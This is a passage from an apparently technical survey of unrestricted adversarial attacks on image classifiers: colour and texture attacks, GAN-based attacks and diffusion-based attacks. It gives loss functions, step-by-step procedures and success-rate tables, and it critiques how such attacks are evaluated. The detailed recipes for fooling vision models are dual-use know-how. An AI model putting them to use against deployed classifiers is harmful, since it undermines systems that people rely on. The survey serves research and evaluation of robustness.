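To decide which colours to keep, the program groups the photograph's colours into eight clusters and measures the colouring network's uncertainty about each. The uncertainty is fairly low for the grey of a road and higher for the colour of an umbrella. The main version of the attack begins with 50 hints that give the true colours in the four clusters with the lowest uncertainty.

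On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, cAdv made ResNet-50 give the attacker's chosen wrong answer 99.78% of the time and VGG19 every time. The hue shift succeeded in 1.20% of cases when Bhattad and colleagues used it for the same task. Images that cAdv made against ResNet-50 fooled VGG19 31.00% of the time, compared with 12.95% for an iterative bounded attack.

More realistic colours made the attack weaker. After JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, 52.33% of the images still fooled ResNet-50 when the hints came from only the most certain cluster, and 38.22% did when they came from all eight. Workers who saw an altered picture beside its original for three seconds picked the altered one as realistic 42.7% of the time with one cluster and 47.6% with eight (guessing would give 50%).

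In another experiment, the researchers gave no hints and instead changed the weights of the colouring network. The results looked unnatural, but they showed which colours push the victim model towards which class. When the target was a golf cart, the picture took on a green tint, like the grass in most photographs of golf carts. When the target was a tench, a freshwater fish, a grey road turned blue, although the car on it was still clearly visible.

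Bhattad and colleagues also devised an attack on texture, tAdv. It finds the photograph of the target class that most resembles the original in a network's internal features, and copies some of its texture. To measure texture, it records which features of VGG19 tend to occur together in adjacent layers. It then changes the original to minimise:

α · L_texture + β · J

L_texture is the difference in texture between the two pictures, and J is again the loss for the wrong class. In the standard setting, α is 250 and β is 0.001, so most of the change comes from the texture term. The program stops after 14 steps because a longer run can turn the photograph into something like a painting.

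This white-box attack succeeded between 97.99% and 99.72% of the time on three ImageNet networks. Workers preferred its images to the originals in 43.3% of comparisons, slightly less often than they preferred images from most versions of cAdv. When tested on images made against ResNet-50, an adversarially trained network with 152 layers misclassified 12.5% of those from cAdv but only 2.10% of those from tAdv. Texture changes consist of fine detail, like the noise used in adversarial training, whereas cAdv changes broad, smooth areas.

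### Borrowing colours from other photographs

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, argued that earlier attacks had given up too much freedom to keep their images natural, and transferred poorly as a result. They let the attacker make large changes but took the colours from real photographs. For each of the 150 kinds of region in ADE20K, they stored 20 palettes found in pictures of that kind. The attacker has no access to the victim model and works with a surrogate:

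1. Run a segmentation network on the photograph and measure the share of the picture that each kind of region covers.
2. Draw one of the 20 stored palettes for each kind of region, and mix them in proportion to those shares. The result is the target palette H.
3. Compute a 3 × 3 matrix T that gives the photograph the same average colour and the same spread of colours as H, and apply it to every pixel.
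4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 50 recoloured versions, and keep the one on which the surrogate does worst.
5. Improve T with 15 gradient steps on the surrogate, changing none of its nine entries by more than 0.2.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 ten times and keep the most damaging picture.

The recolouring in step 3 is:

x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H, with T Σ Tᵀ = Σ_H

Here μ and μ_H are the average colours of the photograph and the target palette. Σ and Σ_H are their covariance matrices, which record how much each colour channel varies and how the channels vary together. With a single channel, T would be the palette's standard deviation divided by the photograph's. If the photograph has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the palette has 60 and 20, then T is 2 and a pixel of 55 becomes 2 · (55 − 50) + 60 = 70.

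The segments only help to choose the target palette. One matrix then recolours the whole picture, so the sky may not get a colour from the sky palettes, and skin may not look like skin. Natural Color Fool therefore protects individual regions less than ColorFool does. Step 5 also brings back a budget, but on the nine numbers in T rather than on the pixels.

Yuan and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. The table shows the share that each model, including the vision transformer DeiT-S, misclassified when ResNet-18 was the surrogate. These rates include photographs that the model misclassifies without any attack, and the first row gives that share separately.

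| Misclassified (%) | ResNet-18 (surrogate) | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 16.1 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 93.4 | 46.9 | 37.0 | 22.2 |
| ReColorAdv | 98.6 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 17.3 |
| ColorFool | 93.0 | 27.8 | 22.9 | 9.2 |
| cAdv | 100.0 | 40.8 | 41.2 | 30.4 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.9 | 72.1 | 66.7 | 32.8 |

The attacks have similar success rates on the surrogate but widely different ones on the other models. The 2018 hue shift, the simplest of the five, fooled VGG-19 more often than the three attacks that followed it. Natural Color Fool did much better than the other four on the convolutional networks, but only slightly better than cAdv on the transformer.

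Much of the attack's success comes from the search, not just the palettes. Recolouring images with random palettes, which requires no model, nearly tripled VGG-19's error rate, from 11.4% to 30.9%. With Inception-v3, another convolutional network, as the surrogate, choosing the worst of 50 versions raised the error rate to 42.2%, and the full procedure raised it to 57.7%.

Yuan and colleagues again used NIMA to measure naturalness, and their pictures scored slightly below the originals. Fazlija and colleagues tested imperceptibility with human participants, and the hue shift, cAdv and Natural Color Fool all failed. Researchers still use colour attacks for comparison, but *ScoreAdv* (2025) counts cAdv and Natural Color Fool among the earlier approaches and notes that more recent ones use diffusion models.

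### When a new colour changes the label

Each of these attacks assumes that a recoloured object keeps its label, but whether it does depends on what the labels are. The red pixel that became green in the first example could belong to a traffic light. If the model only has to identify traffic lights, the label stays the same and a wrong answer is an error. But if the model has to decide whether a car should stop, the attack changes the correct answer, and a model that detects a green light is right. Similarly, a yellow banana turned green is still a banana, but a machine that sorts fruit by ripeness should now put it in a different box.

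Changing colours can change the correct label in object recognition too. ImageNet has separate classes for red, grey and Arctic foxes, and one for Granny Smith apples, which are green. If an attack turns a Granny Smith red and the model no longer labels it a Granny Smith, most people would say the model was right. The definition by Fazlija and colleagues excludes such images, but only people can judge whether the original label still applies. The measures in these papers don't check this, because NIMA scores and comparisons with an original only assess how a picture looks.

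Plausible colours don't solve the problem and may make it worse. ColorFool protects only people, plants, sky and water, so it may give a traffic light any colour. Natural Color Fool uses colours that real objects have, but real traffic lights can be red or green, so it could still turn a red light green. That change would look natural and alter the signal's meaning, whereas a purple light would look strange but wouldn't signal drivers to go.

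Defending a model by training it to ignore colour tends to lower its accuracy, because colour is often useful evidence. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and Feizi's network lost 3.9 points of accuracy when trained on grey images, and Hosseini and Poovendran's lost about the same when trained on randomly recoloured ones, although none of the ten classes is defined by its colour. The loss was larger on ImageNet, where Yuan and colleagues found that converting unaltered photographs to grey raised VGG-19's error rate from 11.4% to 26.7%. A network trained on grey images would probably lose less, but it would still have trouble telling a Granny Smith from a red apple.

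## Sampling adversarial images from a generative model

An attacker who generates a new picture, rather than warping or recolouring a labelled photograph, doesn't start with a known label. If he uses a generative model to make a picture of a mushroom, the attack only counts if the picture really shows one, and it may not.

### Searching the latents of a GAN

In the latent search of Song and colleagues, g is the GAN's generator, z the latent, y the class that the picture should show and y_a the wrong answer that the attacker wants. The victim model gives class y the probability f(y | x), and the GAN's auxiliary classifier gives it c(y | x). The attack adjusts z to minimise L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where:

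L₀ = −log f(y_a | g(z, y))
L₁ = (1/m) Σᵢ max( |zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0 )
L₂ = −log c(y | g(z, y))

L₀ falls as the victim model becomes more confident in the wrong class. L₁ is the latent budget, which penalizes each of the latent's m entries for moving more than ε from its value in the random starting latent z⁰. L₂ falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident that the picture shows the intended class. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms.

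The search uses L₂ in place of a human judge. This works only if the auxiliary classifier and the victim tend to make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues assumed but did not test directly. In a variant of the attack, the search could also add noise to the generated image, up to 0.3 of the brightness range on MNIST and 0.03 on the other datasets.

They used MNIST, photographed house numbers from SVHN, and celebrity faces from CelebA, which the victim model had to classify as male or female. They chose these datasets because online workers can label digits and faces with less doubt than the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Five workers labelled each generated image, and the majority vote was treated as its true label. Workers could also mark an image as not legitimate or as belonging to no class. On real MNIST digits, the majority vote was right 99.6% of the time.

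Two of the attacked networks were MNIST classifiers with certificates against bounded noise of up to 0.1 per pixel. The certificates guaranteed that a bounded attack of that size could succeed on at most 35.0% of images for one network and 5.8% for the other. For each digit, the researchers generated 1,000 images that the network misclassified, and counted how many the workers labeled as the intended digit. The success rates were 86.6% and 88.8%. The certificates still hold, because they cover only small changes to existing images.

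The attack also worked on adversarially trained networks. The table gives success rates, with a bounded attack for reference.

| Adversarially trained victim | Bounded attack (%) | GAN search (%) | GAN search with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.4 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| House numbers | 59.9 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| Celebrity faces | 20.5 | 91.1 | 86.7 |

The attacks had different tasks. The GAN search had to cause one particular wrong answer, while the bounded attack could cause any wrong answer but had to stay within its perturbation budget.

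A bounded attack can match the GAN search's success rate if it is allowed large enough changes to each pixel, but its images are then easier to spot as fakes than the GAN's. With changes of up to 0.31 per pixel, projected gradient descent succeeded 86.0% of the time against the weaker certified network. When workers saw one of the resulting images next to a real digit, they picked out the fake 92.9% of the time. They picked out the GAN's digits 76.8% of the time, still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

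The images fooled other networks less often. Song and colleagues took the worker-confirmed images that had fooled the adversarially trained MNIST network and tested them on other networks. A ResNet with ordinary training still classified 92.7% of them correctly, or 73.8% when the search had added noise. Most of the images therefore exploited mistakes specific to the network they were built against.

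### Adapting the generator to its victim

Song and colleagues never changed the generator itself, so a victim trained on enough of its adversarial images can learn to classify them. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, found that adversarial training quickly stopped the latent search. Their own attack changes the generator's weights instead of searching for a latent. They start from a trained GAN and continue its training with an extra loss for fooling the victim:

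l_attack = f(x)_y − max f(x)_c over all c ≠ y

Here f(x)_c is the victim model's score for class c. The loss is positive when the intended class has the highest score and negative when another class scores higher.

Adding this loss to the GAN's ordinary loss did not work. The researchers found that, in a generator trained from scratch, the gradients of the two losses came to point in almost exactly opposite directions, so each step that made images more adversarial also made them less realistic. Starting from a trained GAN reduced the conflict. They also shaped the combined loss so that stronger misclassification reduced it only slightly, and they used it at only a random share of training steps, with the ordinary loss at the rest. When they used the combined loss at every step, nearly all the images fooled the victim, but they looked unnatural and might no longer have shown the intended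 class.

Human workers gave the intended label to 80% of Dunn and colleagues' images that the stronger of the two certified MNIST networks misclassified, compared with 88.8% for Song and colleagues. Dunn and colleagues also used an easier standard, accepting any recognisable picture, realistic or not. But their attack still worked after 30 rounds of adversarial training. In each round they fine-tuned the GAN against the current victim, added 80,000 of its images to the training set, and trained the victim until it classified almost all of them correctly. A newly fine-tuned GAN could still fool the final victim. Human workers did not check the images from this experiment, so some of the later successes may be badly drawn digits.

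The attack is also fast once the GAN has been fine-tuned. Each image takes one pass through the generator, compared with 100 to 500 rounds of search. The researchers put the speed-up at 400 to 2,000 times, not counting the fine-tuning, which the attacker has to repeat for every victim model. They also applied the method to BigGAN, a large ImageNet generator. When any wrong answer counted, it fooled ResNet-152 more than 99% of the time after at most 40 training steps. When the attack had to produce a chosen wrong class, which is harder, the Inception score typically fell from 70 to 12. This automatic score is higher when generated images are varied and easy to classify, so a drop that large means the images had become much worse.

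### Coarse and fine changes

*Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gave the attacker more control over what changes. It used StyleGAN, whose generator builds an image in 18 layers from coarse to fine. A set of style variables y controls each layer, and noise variables η add small random details such as the exact position of hairs. In a generator trained on bedrooms, the style variables set the camera's viewpoint in the early layers, the furniture in the middle layers, and colours and materials in the late layers.

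The attack starts from the values that produced a normal image and repeats one of two updates until the victim gives a wrong answer:

y ← y − ε · sign(∇_y J)
η ← η − δ · sign(∇_η J)

J is the victim model's loss for the wrong class, by default the class to which it assigned the lowest probability. The update is the same as in a bounded attack, but it is applied to the generator's variables instead of the pixels. The attacker can restrict the update to certain layers, for example to change the layout of a room without changing its colours. When any wrong class counted as a success, the attack usually needed between 2 and 10 steps.

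Most of the experiments used LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects. Three workers labelled each of 4,800 adversarial images, and their majority vote matched the intended class for 98.7% of the images with altered style and 99.7% of those with altered noise. When asked whether single images were real, the workers accepted 74.7% of StyleGAN's ordinary images, 74.3% of those with altered noise and 70.8% of those with altered style. The attack therefore made the generated images only slightly less convincing.

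Poursaeed and colleagues also tested an ImageNet classifier certified as robust to small l2 changes. Its accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% with altered noise and 21.7% with altered style. The style changes were coarser and reduced accuracy more, as one would expect with a defence built against fine noise.

### From GANs to diffusion models

These attacks worked best on digits, faces and single kinds of scene, which GANs also generated best. On ImageNet, they produced poor images. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, attribute this to the way GANs use their latents. The generator is trained on random latents, but the attack moves the latent along the victim model's gradient, so it is no longer a random sample. The latent also has few dimensions compared with the image, so a small change to it can distort the picture or turn it into an image of another class.

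A diffusion model gives the attacker more places to intervene, because it produces an image over tens or hundreds of denoising steps and the attacker can make a very small adversarial change at each one. The next step removes the parts of that change that look like noise and keeps the parts that fit the image. Diffusion models also produce better images than GANs and train more reliably. The attack needs no training, because it can use a published model unmodified.

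### Adding the victim's gradient to each step

Diffusion models already had a mechanism for this, called classifier guidance. At step t, the model has a noisy image x_t and calculates the average μ(x_t) of the slightly cleaner images that could come next. To steer the result towards class y, the program shifts this average along the gradient of a classifier:

μ(x_t) + s · σ_t² · ∇ log p(y | x_t)

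The shift makes class y more likely. Its size depends on the guidance scale s and on σ_t², the variance of the random noise at that step.

Dai and colleagues use the victim model as the classifier and the wrong class as the label. The program first takes a normal denoising step to x_{t−1}, and then adds:

x*_{t−1} = x_{t−1} + s · σ_t² · ∇ log p_f(y_a | x_{t−1})

Here p_f(y_a | x) is the probability that the victim gives the wrong class y_a. In ordinary guidance, the classifier's gradient and the desired content of the picture agree. In the attack they conflict, so something else has to keep the picture in class y. This is classifier-free guidance. The diffusion model estimates the noise once with the label y and once without any label, and the program exaggerates the difference:

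ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(x_t, y) − w · ε(x_t)

A positive w moves the image further towards y than the label alone would. Each round therefore makes the image more like a mushroom to the diffusion model and more like, say, a snail to the victim.

The form of the push follows from Bayes' rule, as the derivation in *ScoreAdv* shows. Without the attack, the next image x comes from a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The attacker wants to draw from the same curve weighted by the probability that the victim answers y_a. Near μ, the logarithm of that probability is roughly a straight line with gradient g, so the logarithm of the weighted curve is:

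−‖x − μ‖² / 2σ² + (x − μ) · g + constant

Completing the square turns this back into a Gaussian with the same variance and mean μ + σ²g. The attack therefore only has to shift each sample by σ²g, with s scaling the shift. The approximation is good only for small shifts, so it doesn't justify using a large s.

Dai and colleagues add a correction to the starting noise. After generating an image x₀, the program computes the victim model's gradient on it, adds a multiple of that gradient to the noise used to generate it, and starts again. This helps because the attack's success depends on the victim's prediction for the finished image, and most intermediate images are too noisy for its predictions to be very informative.

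*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) runs projected gradient descent on the image after each denoising step. It keeps the changes within an l2 distance proportional to that step's noise level, so the limit shrinks as the image becomes clearer. The attack stops perturbing the image once the victim model gives any wrong answer. Dai and colleagues object that such perturbations disrupt the denoising process and lower image quality. The derivation above gives their own adversarial step a theoretical basis, but it does not by itself show that the resulting images look better.

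Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the same conflict the definition of an adversarial image. In their probabilistic method, such an image is a sample from the product of two distributions:

p(x) ∝ p_victim(x) · p_distance(x)

The victim distribution favours images that the victim misclassifies, and the distance distribution favours images close to the original. Their product is p, so a sampler that follows the gradient of log p adds the gradients of their logarithms. The kind of attack depends on the distance. If p_distance is a Gaussian centred on the original's pixel values, its logarithm penalises squared l2 distance, and the method resembles a bounded attack with a soft limit. A distance that measures meaning would instead let the pixels change freely as long as the meaning stayed similar.

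### Comparing the diffusion attacks

*ScoreAdv* uses the same update as AdvDiff and also corrects the starting noise. Its main addition is an optional reference photograph. A saliency map marks the parts of the photograph that matter most to the victim model's correct classification, and the attack blends those parts back in at each step, with noise added to match that step. AdvDiffuser has a similar option, and both attacks come close to editing the photograph when they use one.

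*ScoreAdv* gives the most direct comparison, using 1,000 ImageNet samples and ResNet-50 as the surrogate model. The averages in the table are over nine other networks, including transformers.

| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 (%) | Average success on nine others (%) | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 94.4 | 23.8 | 72.7 | 0.276 |
| cAdv | 92.5 | 32.3 | 69.6 | 0.246 |
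| Natural Color Fool | 91.4 | 36.9 | 70.9 | 0.355 |
| AdvDiffuser | 91.4 | 45.6 | 45.4 | 0.137 |
| AdvDiff | 92.1 | 49.7 | not given | not given |
| ScoreAdv | 97.6 | 51.2 | 44.9 | 0.124 |

The diffusion attacks transfer better than the colour attacks and have lower FID and LPIPS. The diffusion attacks differ little from one another, and ScoreAdv is only 1.5 points ahead of AdvDiff in transfer here. With a vision transformer as the surrogate, its lead grows to 7 points, but much of that comes from one network, on which ScoreAdv scored 85.2% and AdvDiff 58.7%.

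It is also unclear what counts as a success. *ScoreAdv* presents these as results for attacks with a chosen wrong class, yet Natural Color Fool and AdvDiffuser are designed only to cause some error. AdvDiff's images also have no reference photograph to be compared with, which may be why the table has no quality scores for them.

Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Chen, Gao and colleagues reported an LPIPS of 0.03 to 0.05 and an FID of 21 to 27 for AdvDiffuser on ImageNet photographs, while *ScoreAdv* reported 0.137 and 45.4 for the same method with different victim models, settings and test images. Chen, Gao and colleagues also included a CIFAR-10 table that is labelled as success rates but seems to show the accuracy that remains after the attack, with 0.27% for an undefended network and between 9.8% and 11.8% for three defended ones. If so, the attack succeeded about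 90% of the time against the defended networks, somewhat short of the "near 100%" in their abstract.

*ScoreAdv* also compares itself with two other attacks from 2025, NatADiff and VENOM, which steers the image with a text prompt. All three had success rates between 96% and 98% on ResNet-50, but their rates differed more when the attacks were transferred to a vision transformer: 6.6% for NatADiff, 17.2% for VENOM and 40.1% for ScoreAdv. The NatADiff row has missing entries, so its figures may come from a different set-up.

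### Cost

Guided sampling is slow because each image needs many passes through a large network. ScoreAdv runs 1,000 denoising steps three times to improve the starting noise, for a total of 3,000 steps per image. AdvDiffuser uses 100 steps for CIFAR-10 and 400 for ImageNet, with up to 25 rounds of gradient descent inside each ImageNet step. On celebrity faces, Chen, Gao and colleagues measured 12.8 seconds per image, compared with 23.6 for the GAN search of Song and colleagues.

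In *TAIGen*, Roy, Jain and colleagues (2025) attack only 3 to 20 of the steps. They look for the point where the noise begins to settle into a recognisable image and make changes only around it, because earlier changes would mostly disappear and later ones would be visible. According to their pseudocode, the program still runs the rest of the 50 or 100 scheduled steps, but without computing the attack. An image takes 6.6 to 12 seconds. They compare this with 125 seconds for an earlier diffusion attack, but they took that figure from the earlier paper, so differences in hardware may explain part of the gap.

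TAIGen alters given photographs, but its l∞ limit applies to the changes it makes inside the diffusion process and doesn't bound the total change in the finished picture. On faces, with a limit of 4/255, the version that succeeded 99.7% of the time had a PSNR (a measure of pixel error) of 28.44 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of nearly 10 levels out of 255. The finished pictures must therefore often lie outside the limit. The abstract reports a PSNR above 30 decibels, but on faces the attack reached that only in versions that succeeded less often (77.8% at 30.83 decibels).

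With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, TAIGen succeeded more often on two small networks that it had no access to (94.2% and 96.4%) than on ResNet-34 (68.8%). Projected gradient descent showed the usual pattern, with 100% on the surrogate and about half that on the small networks. Roy and colleagues suggest that their attack balances several aims and so exploits the surrogate less. Another possibility is that passing a photograph through the diffusion model degrades it in a way that reduces the accuracy of small networks most. Running the same photographs through the diffusion model without any attack would show how much of the success comes from the attack.

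### When the generator produces the wrong class

Suppose an attacker requests an image of a 3, the generator produces an 8, and the victim model classifies it as an 8. An automatic count records a successful attack because the classification differs from the requested label, even though the victim model is correct and the error is the generator's.

Such cases can make up a large share of the successes even if the generator is good. Let q be the share of pictures that show the wrong class, and e the share of the correct pictures that the victim misclassifies. If the victim classifies the wrong-class pictures correctly, the generator is responsible for this share of the apparent errors:

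q / (q + (1 − q) · e)

If both rates are 2%, that is about half. Dunn and colleagues measured something close to this. They collected pictures from an ordinary MNIST generator that the victim classified differently from the requested label, and human workers gave the requested label to only 66% of them. In the rest, the generator had produced the wrong digit or an unclear picture. After fine-tuning, the share with the right label rose to 80%, so in this case the attack produced a higher proportion of real errors than ordinary sampling did.

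A search can also make the problem worse, because it can satisfy the loss by turning the picture into the wrong class. Song and colleagues argued theoretically that when the generator and the victim disagree about an image's class, the victim is more likely to be wrong, but the argument rests on strong assumptions. The workers' votes supported it for most digits, with more than 80% of the images keeping their label. For the digit 1, only 48.3% of the images made to attack one certified network kept their label, and 57.3% of those made to attack the other. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, so an added hook or bar can easily turn it into a 7 or a 4.

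A generated face's apparent gender can change gradually. Poursaeed and colleagues reported that adversarial images generated with StyleGAN cut a gender classifier's accuracy from 95.7% to zero, but they also noticed that some of the women's faces had become more masculine and some of the men had lost their beards. They checked labels only for the LSUN images, whose classes include bedrooms, churches and cars. Some of the classifier's apparent errors on faces may therefore have been reasonable classifications of the altered faces.

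Diffusion attacks have the same weakness in their formula. They push the sample towards y_a in the same way that ordinary guidance does to produce a picture of class y_a. If s is small, the diffusion model's own label keeps the picture a mushroom, but if s is large enough, the sampler should start to produce a snail. *ScoreAdv* found that stronger guidance raised the success rate but worsened the FID. An automatic success rate cannot distinguish a fooled victim model from a picture whose class has actually changed.

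Dai and colleagues recognise the problem and call such pictures "flipped-label" examples. They argue that GANs produce them more often than diffusion models, and that measures of image quality can reveal failures that do not show up in the success rate. This is true of distorted pictures, but a sharp, natural-looking picture of a snail barely worsens the FID of a set of ImageNet pictures, even if the attacker requested a mushroom, and only checking the label would catch the error.

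Song and colleagues, Dunn and colleagues, and Poursaeed and colleagues all had people label at least some of their images. Chen, Gao and colleagues, *ScoreAdv*, and Roy and colleagues give success rates without human labels. This matters for the claim that diffusion models overtook GANs. Against the same adversarially trained gender classifier, AdvDiffuser had a success rate of 99.1% and the GAN search 91.1%. Song and colleagues reported the GAN figure after discarding images that workers labelled differently, while the AdvDiffuser figure seems to count every wrong answer. That difference alone could explain the eight-point gap. The FID comparison, 8.4 against 15.6, does not depend on labels and is better evidence that the diffusion model's faces are more natural.

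Starting from a reference photograph reduces the risk, because the original object largely stays in the picture. Attacks that generate images from scratch have no original object to preserve. Checking their images is also harder on ImageNet than on digits, since a worker who can tell a 3 from an 8 may not be able to tell one breed of terrier from another.

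## Editing a photograph inside a diffusion model

An attacker can combine a generator's realism with a known label by having a diffusion model slightly redraw a labelled photograph. Many recent transfer attacks do this by running the denoising process in reverse to turn the photograph into a noisy latent, changing the latent to raise a surrogate model's loss, and denoising the result. The final picture keeps most of the original scene, and the changes look more like redrawn texture than static.

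### From photograph to latent and back

The attacks described here use Stable Diffusion, an openly available model that makes images from text. Its encoder compresses a photograph into a latent z₀. During training, the program mixes z₀ with random noise ε in proportions that depend on the step t:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, where almost nothing of the photograph remains. To denoise, the network looks at z_t and produces an estimate e of the noise in it. A sampler called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit model) uses e to estimate the clean latent, then mixes the same e back in at the lower level of the previous step:

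ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · e) / √ᾱ_t
z_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · ẑ₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · e

DDIM adds no fresh random noise, so the same starting latent always produces the same picture, and the steps can be run in reverse. DDIM inversion does this by swapping t and t−1 in the two formulas, moving from the photograph's latent towards noise. If the attacker then denoises without changing anything, the result is nearly the same photograph. Using random noise instead of inversion would change the details.

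The return is only approximate. The upward step should use the noise estimate for z_t, but z_t is not yet known, so the program uses the estimate for z_{t−1} instead. Suppose that a latent has a single entry, 1.118, that ᾱ goes from 0.81 to 0.64, and that the noise estimate e is 0.5. Inversion then gives 1.100. If the network estimates 0.52 on the way back, the result is 1.113 instead of 1.118. These small errors can add up over many steps.

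### DiffAttack

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turned this editing technique into an attack, DiffAttack. For a photograph of a fox, it works as follows:

1. Encode the photograph and run DDIM inversion for 5 steps of a 20-step schedule, which leaves the layout of the scene intact.
2. Tune the input that stands for "no text" until denoising reproduces the photograph closely.
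3. Denoise the latent with the caption "fox", decode it, and show the picture to the surrogate.
4. Adjust the latent to lower a combined loss with three terms.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 30 rounds, and try the final picture on the victim models.

The loss is:

10 · L_attack + 10,000 · L_transfer + 100 · L_structure

L_attack is the negative of the surrogate's loss for the correct class, so lowering it makes the surrogate less likely to predict that class. The other two terms use the diffusion model's attention maps.

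Cross-attention connects the caption to the picture. For the word "fox", it gives every position in the latent a weight, and the weights are usually largest where the fox is. L_transfer is the variance of these weights, averaged over the denoising steps. Four positions with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.0675, and four equal weights have a variance of zero. Lowering L_transfer therefore spreads the attention more evenly, until the model no longer associates the word with any one place. The idea is that if the diffusion model can't locate the fox, the picture should also cause errors in classifiers the attacker has never seen.

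Self-attention relates positions in the picture to one another, so its maps show which parts belong together. DiffAttack keeps an unaltered copy of the inverted latent, and L_structure is the squared difference between the self-attention maps of this copy and those of the latent being altered. Minimizing L_structure keeps the fox's outline in place while its texture changes.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ten other networks misclassified an average of 60.8% of DiffAttack's images, compared with 59.1% for the best of five bounded attacks, 42.2% for Natural Color Fool and 10.6% for the unaltered photographs. DiffAttack had a larger advantage over the bounded attack in FID, where lower is better, scoring 62.6 against 79.8. The unaltered photographs scored 57.8. DiffAttack had the highest transfer rate with four of the six surrogates. With Inception-v3 it reached only 34.6%, compared with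 41.6% for a bounded attack, and it was also narrowly beaten with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network.

The attention losses are a prominent part of the method, but they contributed little. In tests with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding the caption raised average transfer from 30.0% to 33.5%, and adding the cross-attention loss raised it only to 34.6%. The number of inversion steps affected image quality most. Going from ten steps to five lowered FID from 97.9 to 66.7, while self-attention and the better starting reconstruction together lowered it only to 62.3. More inversion steps bring the latent closer to pure noise, which gives the attacker more freedom, but the later denoising steps then magnify the attacker's changes.

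Chen, Chen and colleagues also tried changing the caption's numerical representation, as many image editors do, instead of the latent, and found that the results transferred poorly. They report that DiffAttack doesn't reliably reach 100% success even on its own surrogate, needs a lot of computation, and rarely makes an unseen model give one particular wrong answer.

### Whether DiffAttack came first

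The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) calls DiffAttack "the first paper of any kind" to craft adversarial examples with a diffusion model. Chen, Chen and colleagues, who created DiffAttack, had claimed this only to the best of their knowledge. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead credits ACA, another attack from 2023, with first exploring the approach. *Latent Magic* (2023), which appeared in the same month as DiffAttack, made adversarial examples in the latent space of Stable Diffusion, but it is only loosely a diffusion attack because it used the encoder and decoder without the denoising.

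The survey's catalogue lists eighteen papers on attacking image classifiers, the earliest from 2023, and none contradicts the claim. But Alotaibi and Ahmed describe the survey as a narrative review focused mainly on language models, and include the image attacks as background. DiffAttack was certainly among the first to optimise a latent through the denoising steps, and may have been the first. Several groups had the same idea within weeks of each other, so their exact order matters little to the history.

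### ACA and the skip gradient

Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues presented ACA in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (2023). ACA inverts the photograph all the way to the noisy end of the schedule, z_T, rather than stopping early as DiffAttack does, and optimises the latent there. This lets it change more of the content, but the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. Each step is a full run of a large network, and ordinary backpropagation keeps the intermediate results of every step in memory.

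ACA avoids this with the skip gradient. With z̄₀ as the latent at the end of denoising and J as the surrogate's loss, it assumes that:

∇J with respect to z_T ≈ ρ · ∇J with respect to z̄₀

The program computes the gradient only as far back as the finished latent z₀, multiplies it by a constant ρ, and applies it to the starting latent z_T. One can justify this with the noising formula, which implies that if the noise stayed fixed, a change of 1 in z_T would change z₀ by the constant 1/√ᾱ_T. This approximation ignores how the network's noise estimates at each step change with z_T.

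The value of ρ matters little in practice. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an update taken from ACA that divides each gradient by its own size, which cancels any positive ρ. The update then adds the result to a running total called momentum and moves the latent by a fixed amount in the direction of the total's sign. The skip gradient therefore amounts to pushing the starting latent in the direction that would most harm the finished one, in the hope that denoising preserves that direction.

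In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, ACA images made against ResNet-50 fooled nine other networks 59.5% of the time, compared with 41.9% for Natural Color Fool. The ACA images differed greatly from the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.37, yet NIMA gave them a higher predicted rating for visual appeal, 5.38 against 4.99.

*SCA* (2024) addresses this loss of likeness. According to the paper, a small change to the latent can greatly change the finished image, while changing the text representation damages the part of the input that carries the image's meaning. SCA replaces DDIM inversion with DDPM inversion, named after the older sampler that adds fresh noise at every step. DDPM inversion recovers a noise sample for each step as well as the starting latent, so it preserves more information about the photograph. Like ACA, SCA estimates the gradient because computing it in full required more memory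 than was available.

### APA and reward hacking

Jiang and colleagues argue that an attacker has two conflicting aims, to keep the picture looking like the original and to make it fool models. A program that maximises both at once can succeed at fooling models by ruining the picture's resemblance to the original. This is reward hacking, in which an optimiser earns a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Their attack, APA (adversary preferences alignment), therefore pursues the two aims one after the other.

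The first stage fine-tunes the diffusion model on the photograph using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small extra matrices and leaves the network's original weights unchanged. The training reward is higher when the network correctly estimates noise added to the photograph. Afterwards the model tends to restore the photograph even from a disturbed latent. Jiang and colleagues also tested images that had gone through only this stage, with no attack. Networks misclassified 7.6% of them, compared with 6.8% of the originals, so the high error rates after the second stage are due to the attack rather than to the passage through the diffusion model.

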